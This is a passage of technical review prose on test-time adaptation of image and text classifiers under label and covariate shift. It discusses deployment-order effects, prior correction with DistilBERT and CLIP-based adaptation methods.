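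Jhawar and Wang looked for this effect in 675 simulated deployments on CIFAR-100-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, and 90 on DomainNet. In each, they compared the unadapted model with four adaptation methods. Some pairs of deployments contained the same images in a different order, and the order could change which of the five options was best. A selection rule based only on summaries that ignore order can't account for this, because those summaries are identical for both deployments. Summaries that track the model's behaviour over time sometimes helped, but the advantage could disappear with other random orderings.

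An encoder pretrained on varied data might represent each class in nearly the same way in both domains, so that correcting for label shift would be enough. The text results in *RLSbench* are consistent with this. Garg and colleagues used DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, and found that adjusting the priors worked about as well as any other method. But this does not show that pretraining was the reason, because the comments in the data may already have been similar across domains.

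Several recent methods build on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) describes a method that updates the estimated class priors as images arrive and uses them to adjust CLIP's predictions. The method corrects only for label shift, and according to the paper, it is challenging to handle covariate shift at the same time. The usual class weights also require the source priors, but nobody has counted how often each class occurs in CLIP's training data.

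The method in *Bayesian Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2025) changes more of the model, updating both the vectors that represent the classes and the label probabilities attached to each vector. It updates these probabilities using the model's own predictions, so early mistakes could reinforce themselves, as they can with pseudo-labels.

CLIP's pretrained features are not stable under every change. Among the methods compared in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025), the highest average accuracy is 50.8% on natural shifts and 12.7% on corrupted images. These figures are for an early, fairly small version of CLIP, and larger encoders may do better. They also do not separate the effect of changed priors from that of changed images.

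Specialized pretraining does not guarantee stable features either. Wang and colleagues found that foundation models trained on large collections of satellite data still had difficulty transferring from one disaster to another. Their results suggest that combining such models with PANDA can help. If so, a better encoder reduces the need for adaptation but does not remove it.
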